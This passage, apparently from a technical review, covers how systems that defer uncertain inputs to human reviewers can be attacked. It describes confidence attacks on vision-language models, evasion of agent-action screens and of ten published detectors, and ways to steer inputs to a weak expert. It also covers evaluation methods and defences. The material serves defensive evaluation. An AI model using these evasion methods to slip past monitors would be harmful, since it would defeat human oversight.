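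Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. They then attacked the network by maximising its confidence in wrong labels, which is the right test for a defence that rejects low-confidence images. The figures below are error rates on images that an attacker could get past the threshold. "House numbers" is SVHN, a set of digits photographed from the street. The unfamiliar attack limits the total change across an image, while the training attack limits the change to each colour value.

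| | Standard adversarial training | Training for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, attack used in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers, unfamiliar attack | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, attack used in training | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar attack | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The method helps most against attacks that the network did not meet in training, but the error rates are still far too high for a system that acts on accepted inputs without review. The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for successful attacks. On the house-number images, the strongest single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image over 84 runs raised it to 39.1%.

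More recent work suggests that higher robust accuracy does not reliably improve how well a network's uncertainty ranks its errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares this ranking across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several adversarial training methods under identical conditions. One method, IKL-AT, averaged 69.90% accuracy over ordinary and attacked images, compared with 68.05% for standard adversarial training. But its score for confident errors, averaged over all thresholds, was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85, where lower is better), and this difference reverses when the networks train with only the most basic image augmentation.

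In another of their measurements, three strong existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images if at most 5% of accepted predictions were allowed to be wrong. People would have to decide the remaining 74% to 82%.

Sournac and colleagues propose a method in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. To get the probabilities, the system adds 1 to each amount and divides each result by their total. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "dog" and none for the others give "dog" a probability of 91/100. With 9 units, the probability is 10/19, or about 53%, so weak evidence produces low confidence. During training, the method searches for the small change to the image that most distorts the amounts of evidence, and penalises the distortion on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of every amount moves by at most ρ, no class probability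 changes by a factor of more than e^(2ρ), so only inputs near the confidence threshold for deferral can switch between the model and a person.

Averaged over ordinary and attacked images, this method reached 71.84% accuracy and a confident-error score of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best earlier method. However, the main tests used attacks that try to make the model predict a wrong label. They don't show how the method would perform against attacks like Galil and El-Yaniv's, which change the model's uncertainty without changing the label it predicts.

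### Confidence attacks on newer models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, ran that kind of attack on four models that answer questions about images. They changed only the image, by at most 8 on the 255-point scale of pixel values, and rejected any change that altered even one character of the model's answer. They attacked seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and the outputs of small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

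They measured each score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5. Across three sets of questions, the typical value ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 without an attack and fell to 0.09 or lower when the attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker who merely assumed that confident answers were correct still lowered the typical value to between 0.29 and 0.44 for the two scores tested this way. That removes much of the protection that Galil and El-Yaniv's requirement seemed to offer.

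Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that accepts confident answers and defers the rest. Using ordinary images, they set the threshold so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, on a set of questions where half the answers were right, accuracy on accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. When the attack targeted the score that the threshold was applied to, accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in all 12 combinations of model and questions.

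Training did not produce a classifier that was both informative and robust. For one model, the classifier that best separated right from wrong answers on ordinary images scored 0.865 on those images but 0.061 under attack. The most robust version scored 0.385 under attack but 0.629 on ordinary images. These classifiers were trained on top of a fixed model, so retraining the whole model might work better.

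Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a second, independently trained model that judged whether the answer was correct. Without an attack, this judge scored a fairly weak 0.655 on average. Its score fell to 0.571 when the attacker targeted only the answering model, to 0.480 when the attacker could query the judge's numerical score, and to 0.287 when the attacker had full access to the judge's internals. An operator can therefore gain something from an independent check, but only while attackers can't query it or access its internals.

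These results assume an attacker who has full access to the answering model and computes a separate change for every image. The changes transferred poorly to other models, unlike those in Galil and El-Yaniv's ImageNet tests. Recompressing an image as a low-quality JPEG also reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by a quarter to two thirds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test methods that ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers, so their study does not show whether those methods would resist the attack better.

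Systems that screen the actions of AI agents have a similar weakness. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found in *One Word Opens the Gate* that when an attack reversed a decision, the new decision had no lower confidence than the original, so sending the lowest-confidence decisions to people did not help.

The operator can also be the attacker. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how an operator can deliberately raise a model's uncertainty for particular groups of users to deny them service, while keeping the model's overall performance high. It proposes a verifiable procedure for auditing the confidence the operator reports. Without such a check, outsiders can't tell whether a user's inputs keep going to review because they are hard or because the operator raised the model's uncertainty about them.

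### Attacks on the allocation itself

When several people or models can receive a deferred input, an attacker can also influence which of them gets it. A threatening message on the forum might pass if it reaches a moderator who doesn't speak the language it is written in. Montreuil and colleagues also describe a financial motive. If a medical system pays specialists for each case, an attacker could steer cases to a specialist who shares the fee with the attacker.

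The study covers systems in which the classifier and the experts are already fixed. A separate network, the rejector, scores each of them and sends the input to the one with the highest score. An attacker can look for a small change to the input that keeps the rejector from sending it to the best choice (an untargeted attack) or for a change that sends it to a particular expert (a targeted attack).

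Montreuil and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories, but the third was weak because it had only a few, and the attacker knew this. They measured the accuracy of the whole system with an existing method and with their own, SARD.

| | Existing method | SARD |
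|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steering to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steering to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steering to weak expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD trains the rejector with a loss that has two parts for each possible recipient j:

loss_j = (ordinary routing loss for j) + ν · (largest change in j's score gaps)

The ordinary part rewards the rejector for choosing j when the other recipients would do badly. The score gaps are the differences between j's score and the other recipients' scores, and the method searches for the change to the input, within the permitted distance, that alters these gaps most. A larger ν makes the routing more stable but leaves less freedom to fit the data. The full loss is a weighted sum of these terms, with more weight on j when the other recipients would make serious errors.

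The method has a consistency guarantee. Suppose the classifier's expected loss is within ε₀ of the best achievable, and the rejector's training loss is within ε₁ of its own minimum. Then the expected loss of the whole system, under the worst permitted changes to the rejector's input, is within ε₀ + Cε₁ of the best achievable, where C is a known constant. As ε₀ and ε₁ shrink to zero, the system's loss therefore approaches the best achievable. In this simple form, the guarantee assumes that the classifier and the rejector can represent any function. It doesn't establish how low the best achievable loss is or certify the routing of any individual input.

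SARD's robust routing lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images by 5.8 percentage points but raised it by 51.4 points under an attack that steers inputs to the weak expert. It therefore improves overall accuracy when more than about 10% of inputs carry that attack. The loss without an attack was smaller in an object-detection test, where robust routing lowered the score from 44.4 to 43.9. Under an untargeted attack, it raised the score from 9.7 to 39.0.

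All these figures assume that the altered input affects only the rejector. Montreuil and colleagues calculated the errors of the classifier and the experts on the original inputs, arguing that operators can make each of them robust separately. In a real system, the classifier or expert would also receive the altered image. A change that sends an image to the classifier could also make the classifier get it wrong, and the 64.8% does not include such errors.

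## Measuring the errors that pass unreviewed under attack

The operators of a deferring system have to attack it themselves to find out how common confident errors could become under attack. They can't estimate this from past inputs, because an attacker looks for inputs that a sample of past traffic does not contain.

### Attacking the whole system

The evaluator starts by fixing the threshold, using ordinary inputs only. Someone who chose it after seeing the attacks could pick a value that happens to stop those attacks and no others. For a detector, the threshold usually comes from a target false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a simple rule for this. They score n ordinary inputs, where a higher score is more suspicious, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score:

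k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the target rate. With 999 inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. The rule keeps the false-positive rate at 5% or less on average if later inputs resemble the sample. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on 5,000 images and tried it on another 5,000, where it flagged 5.58%.

The evaluator then states what the attacker knows and may change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the system has a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the whole system, including the detector's internal parameters. The evaluator might let the attacker change each colour value in a photograph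 by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or replace at most five letters in a message.

Next comes the search. For each test input, the evaluator looks for a permitted version that the system accepts and labels wrongly. Both conditions have to hold for the same version, so nobody can get the answer by attacking the model and the deferral rule separately and multiplying the two success rates. With a confidence threshold above 0.5, one search covers both conditions. The evaluator maximises the probability of the most likely wrong label,

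max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)

where y is the correct label and x′ is the altered input. If the maximum reaches the threshold, the system accepts x′ and gets it wrong.

Finally, the evaluator counts every input for which at least one run of the search succeeded. This count is a lower bound on the number of inputs where the system can fail, because the search may have been too weak to find some of them. This is why Stutz and colleagues found a much higher error rate over 84 attack runs than in the strongest single run.

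### Which outcomes count as failures

The standard measure is robust error with detection. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it as the share of inputs x, with correct label y, for which either of these holds:

f(x) ≠ y

f(x′) is neither y nor "reject", for some x′ within distance ε of x

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs on which the system doesn't fail. The system fails on an input if it misclassifies or rejects the unaltered version, or if it accepts and misclassifies any permitted variant.

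Rejecting an unaltered input has to count as a failure because a system could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything, or a nearly perfect score by accepting only the easiest 1% of inputs. Rejecting an altered input never counts as a failure under this definition, however slight the alteration, so the measure does not cover attackers who want to fill the review queue.

In a deferring system, a moderator still has to decide each rejected ordinary message, so a rejection is not yet an error. This makes the single figure hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator takes the 1,000 messages from the worked example and searches for variants of each that the system accepts but gets wrong, with the following invented results.

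| Unaltered message | Messages | Messages with an accepted, wrong variant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 784 | 300 |
| Accepted and wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Deferred | 200 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 436 |

The robust error with detection is (200 + 16 + 300) / 1,000 = 51.6%. It includes all 200 deferred messages, although the attacker found no way to get 80 of them past the moderators. It does not distinguish those 80 from the other 120, which an attacker can disguise so that they never reach a moderator. The operators need separate figures for the share of ordinary messages that the system defers, which is 20%, and the share of messages that an attacker could turn into confident errors, which is 43.6%.

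Some researchers penalize abstention only on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, an attacker inserts inputs into a stream that the learner classifies one at a time. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, since the attacker could otherwise increase the learner's penalty without limit. However, the learner can't compute its own penalty for abstaining, because it never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. The forum's operators can't tell which live messages come from an attacker either, so they need a test set of messages whose origin they know.

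### Ten detectors and the attacks that bypassed them

Carlini and Wagner showed why the attack has to take the whole defence into account. They tested ten detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even when the attack ignored the detector, six were much less effective than their designers had believed. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Five gave no additional protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

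One of the defences retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had built to fool the original network. They then ran the same attack on the retrained network, treating "attacked" as one more label to avoid, and the attack succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

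Other defences kept the detector as a separate network. To attack these, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single classifier with one more class than the original. If Z_F(x)_j is the original classifier's score for class j and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets the score

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)_j

This score is the highest exactly when the detector flags the image, provided the classifier's top score is positive. An ordinary attack that makes the combined classifier choose a particular wrong label therefore both fools the original classifier and evades the detector. The attack succeeded on every digit.

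The detector that held up best used Monte Carlo dropout and flagged an image if the predictions varied too much from run to run. Against an attack that ignored it, it detected 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, it still caught 60%. They found that the detector's score varied too widely in size for their search method to work well, so they stopped trying to reduce it directly and looked for an image that fooled many fixed copies of the randomised network together. This attack succeeded 98% of the time on digits, but it needed larger changes. The distance from the original image was 3.68 instead of 2.05 on digits. On photographs it was about five times the usual distance, though people still couldn't see the changes.

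An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a 60% detection rate for a defence that stops almost no attacks. Keeping the trained network secret would have given little protection. Carlini and Wagner built attacks on a copy trained with different data, and 90% of the resulting digit images also fooled the original network.

They recommended that anyone proposing a detector show that it withstands attackers who know about it, and test it on more than handwritten digits. They also asked for the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, preferably 1%, because a detector with 60% overall accuracy might never flag an ordinary image or might flag many of them.

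### Current practice

Yun and colleagues follow much of this advice. Their detector flags an image if the classifier's later layers don't fit its earlier ones as they do for ordinary images, or if small transformations change the prediction unusually easily. Against AutoAttack, which isn't designed to evade the detector, it rated an attacked CIFAR-10 image as more suspicious than an ordinary one over 99.9% of the time.

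They then attacked the classifier and the detector together by searching for the change to the image, of at most 8 on the 255-point scale, that minimises

−(classification loss) + λ · (detector score)

The first term rewards wrong predictions and the second rewards a low detector score. The best balance for the attacker isn't known in advance, so Yun and colleagues tried three values of λ. With the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the attack got a wrong answer past the detector on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. A detector that looks almost perfect against fixed attacks can therefore miss most attacks that are designed to evade it.

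The same detector did far better with an adversarially trained classifier, and together they resisted attack on about 93% of images at the same threshold. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of attacks and that stronger ones still need to be tested.

These percentages differ from robust accuracy with detection because they leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and don't count the rejection of ordinary images as a failure. The difference is largest when the threshold flags many ordinary images. In another of their tests, with a smaller limit on changes to the images, the system resisted the attack on 99.58% of images when the threshold flagged half of all ordinary images. By Tramèr's definition, its robust accuracy could not have exceeded about 50%, because each rejected ordinary image counts as a failure.

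### Detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that a deferring system's task is only slightly easier than that of a classifier that has to answer every time, at least if we ignore computing time. Many researchers have assumed that deferring is easier because the system only needs to recognise an attacked input and call a person, rather than classify the input correctly.

His example compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% against changes of up to 4/255 in each colour value. Defence B can also reject images, and has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% against changes of up to 8/255. Most specialists would doubt the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without additional data reached only about 79% at 4/255 in 2022. The claim for B is harder to judge, because detectors had no comparable record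 of reliable results. But according to the theorem, anyone who has B can use it to build A, although A may run very slowly.

The construction works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. A detector that is robust on an input x at distance ε labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every variant within ε. Suppose the new classifier receives x̂, a variant that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x.

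If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the label of x̂. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never accepts an input that close to x with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

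A detector with a given robust error at distance ε can be turned into a classifier whose robust error at ε/2 is no higher. The proof depends on counting rejected ordinary inputs as failures, because otherwise the classifier's search for a nearby input that the detector accepts could find nothing. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

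For the forum, distance could be the number of replaced characters. Suppose a detector is robust to four replacements, and a 200-character message arrives with two letters replaced by look-alikes. If the detector rejects it, the slow classifier tries other messages that differ from it in at most two characters. With 99 alternatives for each character, there are about 195 million such messages. For an image, there are too many possibilities to search in practice.

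The theorem is therefore useful for checking claims about detectors rather than for building classifiers. Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this kind would be almost as surprising as a fast one. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained classifiers already label 100% of their training images correctly under attack. This argument is separate from the proof and rests on what researchers knew in 2022.

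He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Some of the papers gave only detection rates, so he estimated the robust error from an upper bound:

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error

The false-negative rate here is the share of attacked inputs that the detector misses. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied that a slow classifier could be more robust than the best one known. The gap in robustness varied, as five of the comparisons show. The Euclidean limit applies to the total change over the whole image, and the other limits apply to the change in each colour value.

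| Data and permitted change | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2.9 (Euclidean) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better than the best known. This is true of most of the 12, but the ImageNet detector with 7% is only two points ahead. The last row shows one of the two detectors that passed the check, though a detector can pass even if its claim is false.

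The clearest failure was a detector for handwritten digits with a claimed accuracy of at least 74% against Euclidean changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore usually replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could distinguish from an unaltered image.

None of the papers proposing the 14 detectors claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and those that tried adaptive attacks probably used weak ones. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

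The theorem also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a slow detector can reject any input that lies within ε/2 of one the classifier labels differently. This detector has the same robust error at ε as the classifier has at ε/2. Proven results fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

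For a deferring system, the theorem links confident errors to the number of ordinary inputs that people must review. Suppose a vendor claims that a system never makes a confident error on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255, and that it defers only 5% of unaltered images. The deferred 5% would be its only failures, so the claim implies a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255, far above the 79% reached in 2022. A vendor without such a classifier should expect the system either to make confident errors or to defer many more unaltered images.

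The same check requires more care with the 93% that Yun and colleagues report, because they use a different measure. Their figure corresponds to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 0.93A − 0.05, where A is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. If A were 85%, for example, this lower bound would be about 74%, which is below Tramèr's benchmark and so not suspicious. If A were 95%, it would be about 83%, and the claim would deserve a closer look.

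Despite the theorem, nobody has shown how to build a fast classifier from a fast detector, and Tramèr thinks his method is unlikely to produce one. Detection may therefore be easier in practice simply because it takes less computing time. A system that rejects inputs can also tolerate changes twice as large at the same robust accuracy, which may be all that operators need if attackers can't make larger changes.

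The argument also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives the example of a sticker placed on part of an image. People usually measure such an attack by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the inequality, so the proof fails. The proof also doesn't apply when someone writes a new threat from scratch, because there is no original message from which to measure the distance ε that the proof halves.

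### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to test for errors that pass unreviewed, without limiting the attacker to small changes. A single confident error defeats a model. To keep models from abstaining all the time, the rules allowed them to abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary images and required correct answers on the rest.

Attackers would have perfect knowledge, including the source code and the trained model, and could submit up to ten images of any kind a day. Each week, the organisers would publish the attacks and ask people to label them. A new defence would have to withstand every image submitted before it. Half of the total prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it, and the other half would go to attackers.

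If a defence survived for 90 days, that would show only that the people who tried had not found a confident error, not that none existed. Any search for attacks has this limitation. The prizes were meant to strengthen the evidence by paying skilled people to keep looking.

The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks, including two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. They released the dataset and some baseline attacks in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, and invited entries. At 80% coverage, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet was right on all the unaltered images but on only 1.6% of those altered by one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on every test at the same coverage, according to Brown and colleagues' leaderboard.

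The full contest seems never to have started. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the contest's web page with a note from April 2020, in which the organisers said they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a catalogue entry updated in December 2025, still lists 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code. The contest therefore produced a carefully designed set of rules, but no evidence about whether any model can avoid confident errors when attackers can submit anything. The perfect scores in the warm-up don't provide that evidence, because Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to handle only the fixed attacks.

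### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

A single confident error is enough under this rule because a real attacker can reuse it. Robust error is the share of starting inputs on which an attack succeeds. If it is 1% on the forum's test messages, an attacker who finds one message that works can post it a thousand times, and every copy will get through. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that no system can prevent this if it decides in advance which inputs to accept. Their solution is to look at a whole batch of unlabeled incoming inputs before deciding which to accept.

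They assume that the correct labels follow some rule f from a known class C. They measure the size of C by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that rules in C can label in every possible combination. For example, if the inputs are points on a line and each rule labels one interval as positive, then d = 2. Two points can get any combination of labels, but no single interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

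Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker then sees everything, including h, and replaces as many inputs as they like in a batch of n ordinary test inputs. Rejectron looks for another rule in C that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the inputs that remain and stops when no such rule exists. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

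Suppose ε is 5% and an attacker posts the same disguised threat 100 times in a batch of 1,000 messages. The classifier h would leave all of them up. The correct rule f agrees with h on every training example but flags the threat, so it disagrees with h on at least 10% of the batch. Rejectron can't stop while the disagreement is that large, so it eventually rejects the threat, and the moderators see it. If the attacker had posted 40 copies, or 4% of the batch, Rejectron might have accepted them all.

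Few errors remain in general for the same reason. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs in the batch, the search could still use f itself as a rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A fairly simple region that contains no training examples is therefore unlikely to contain many ordinary inputs.

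With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following shares are at most ε*, whatever the attacker does:

- wrong predictions on accepted inputs, as a share of the whole batch
- rejected inputs, as a share of the original batch before the attacker changed it

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

With d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε* is about 47% for n = 1,000, 5.9% for n = 100,000 and 2.0% for n = 1,000,000, where n is both the number of training examples and the size of the batch.

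The guarantee limits confident errors as a share of all inputs, but it does not limit selective risk. If the attacker controlled most of the batch and the system accepted only a tenth of it, an ε* of 5.9% would allow more than half of the accepted predictions to be wrong. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on the review share, because an attacker can always submit inputs that the system should reject, but that share cannot exceed ε* plus the attack share. If attackers altered 10% of the forum's messages and ε* were 5.9%, at most 15.9% would go to the moderators.

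The guarantee requires that the class C contain the correct rule and that its VC dimension d be small compared with n. For modern neural networks, d is typically at least as large as the number of weights, often many millions, so the formula gives an ε* above 100% and guarantees nothing. A better analysis could not improve the dependence on n much, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes, every method's errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). Without an attacker, the error can shrink roughly in proportion to d/n.

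Wrong or ambiguous labels also weaken the result. If the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%. Rejectron comes close to this limit. Later algorithms also allow for such mismatches. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives error and rejection rates that depend on λ, which measures how well a single rule can fit both the training and test data.

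*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error by (λ + training error)/η′, where η′ is the permitted rejection rate on ordinary inputs. If λ and the training error add up to 1% and the system may reject 5% of ordinary inputs, the bound allows an error of up to 20%.

The correct rule must also stay the same between training and use. A new kind of threat is consistent with this assumption if f already labels it correctly, but a change in the forum's policy on what counts as a threat violates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method when the training data underrepresents some groups of people, because the system may then reject their inputs more often.

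A small, controlled experiment tested a variant of Rejectron that needs no labels to decide what to reject. An attacker found images of handwritten letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. The variant achieved high accuracy, and most of what it rejected came from the attacker. However, the theorem behind Rejectron does not cover the networks that a real forum would use.

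*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that carry out a sequence of actions and hand over to an expert when the situation no longer resembles their training.

The forum would also have to wait for a full batch before deciding which messages to accept. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check after the fact when decisions can't wait. The forum could act on each message immediately, run Rejectron once a day, and send the rejected messages to its moderators. A repeated threat could then stay up for a day before a moderator read it.

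## How accurate reviewers are on the inputs they receive

Sending a disguised threat to a moderator does no good if the moderator leaves it up too. The worked example assumes that moderators decide 90% of deferred messages correctly. Operators of a real system have to measure this figure, h, on the messages their deferral rule sends to people.

Reviewers' accuracy on all inputs is a poor substitute for their accuracy on the deferred ones. Suppose moderators working without a model would make 40 errors in 1,000 messages, and 20 of those errors would be among the 200 messages that the rule defers. The moderators would be right on 96% of all messages but only 90% of the deferred ones. Using 0.96 for h instead of 0.90 would give R = 0.976 instead of 0.964, a prediction of 24 errors when the system makes 36.

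Deferred inputs aren't always harder for people, though. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and neural networks classify the same 4,800 images, with varying amounts of added noise. On some images, all six human judges were right and highly confident while at most one of five networks was right. On others, at least four networks were right and at most one person was. A deferral rule might send people mostly one kind of image or the other, so the operators can't work out h from the human baseline.

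### Measuring reviewer accuracy

The evaluator draws a random sample of the inputs that the system defers under the rule and threshold it uses in deployment. A sample of all traffic would consist mostly of accepted inputs, which reviewers never see. For attacked inputs, the evaluator can run adaptive attacks on the system and keep the altered inputs that it defers. An attacker who expects a person to read the input may also word it to mislead that person, for example by phrasing a threat as a joke between friends, so the test set needs such inputs too.

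Reviewers then decide the sampled inputs under their usual time limits, without seeing the model's answer or its confidence. If the everyday interface shows the model's answer, a second group of reviewers should see it too, because h in the identity is the accuracy of the process the operator actually uses. If the evaluator assigns reviewers to the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' scores measures the effect of showing the answer.

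If separate adjudicators supply the correct answers, they should not see the reviewers' decisions or the model's output. Adjudicators who know a reviewer's decision may lean towards it, which would inflate h.

The evaluator should report attacked and ordinary inputs separately. Suppose 10 of the forum's 200 deferred messages are disguised threats. The moderators recognize 7 of them and are right on 173 of the other 190. Their accuracy is 90% overall but 70% on attacked messages, and only the 70% belongs in the inequality for attacked inputs. Ten messages are far too few to measure accuracy on attacked inputs, since the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%. With 300 attacked messages, the interval would extend about five points either side of 70%.

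### Images altered to fool models can also mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks designed for networks also work on people who have very little time to look. They grouped ImageNet categories into three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a change of 32 on the 255-point colour scale that would make ten networks choose the other category in the pair. An extra first layer in each network blurred the image roughly as the human eye does, so the attack could not rely on details people can't see.

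Thirty-eight people then saw the images for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a quick series of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between the two categories. Many of them worked on more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 sets of answers. In 69 of these, people were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals.

The alterations might have lowered accuracy just by adding noise. To check, Elsayed and colleagues turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its connection with the picture. People were less accurate with the upright alteration than with the upside-down one in 61 of the 91 sets. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted category significantly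 more often than chance in all three pairs, so the alterations pushed them towards a particular answer.

The altered images generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. A moderator usually has seconds or minutes, so these results don't provide a realistic value for h, but they give operators a reason to test reviewers at the speed they actually work, including on busy days. The attack was also indirect, since the search used the networks' responses but not people's. In a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) again found an effect on people.

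An attacker can change what an image shows as well as add noise to it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The manipulated images reversed an AI model's diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally diagnosed correctly. After the cancerous tissue was removed, the model missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had originally detected.

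Five specialists in breast imaging marked each of 436 mammograms, half of them manipulated, as real, not real or unsure. Next they studied 100 real mammograms, each side by side with its manipulated version and an image of the difference between the two. After this training, they judged a new set of 440.

| Experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognized before | Real images recognized after |
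|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the training raised the share of fakes spotted from 46% to 49% and lowered the share of real images recognized from 83% to 78%. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The radiologist with 13 years' experience spotted 14 percentage points more of the fakes, but the share of real images she recognized fell by 16 points, so she seems to have become more suspicious rather than better at telling fakes from real images. Extra time did not help much either. The two who spent longest on the images were less accurate overall than the other three.

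Before training, the five radiologists spotted between 24% and 68% of the images from which the attack had removed a cancer. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis, so these percentages are not values of h for detecting cancer. But a radiologist who believes a manipulated image may be unable to reach the right diagnosis from it. In a clinic, radiologists would also have the patient's history and earlier scans, which could reveal some of the fakes. But fakes would be much rarer than in this test, and people tend to miss rare things.

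### What reviewers are judging

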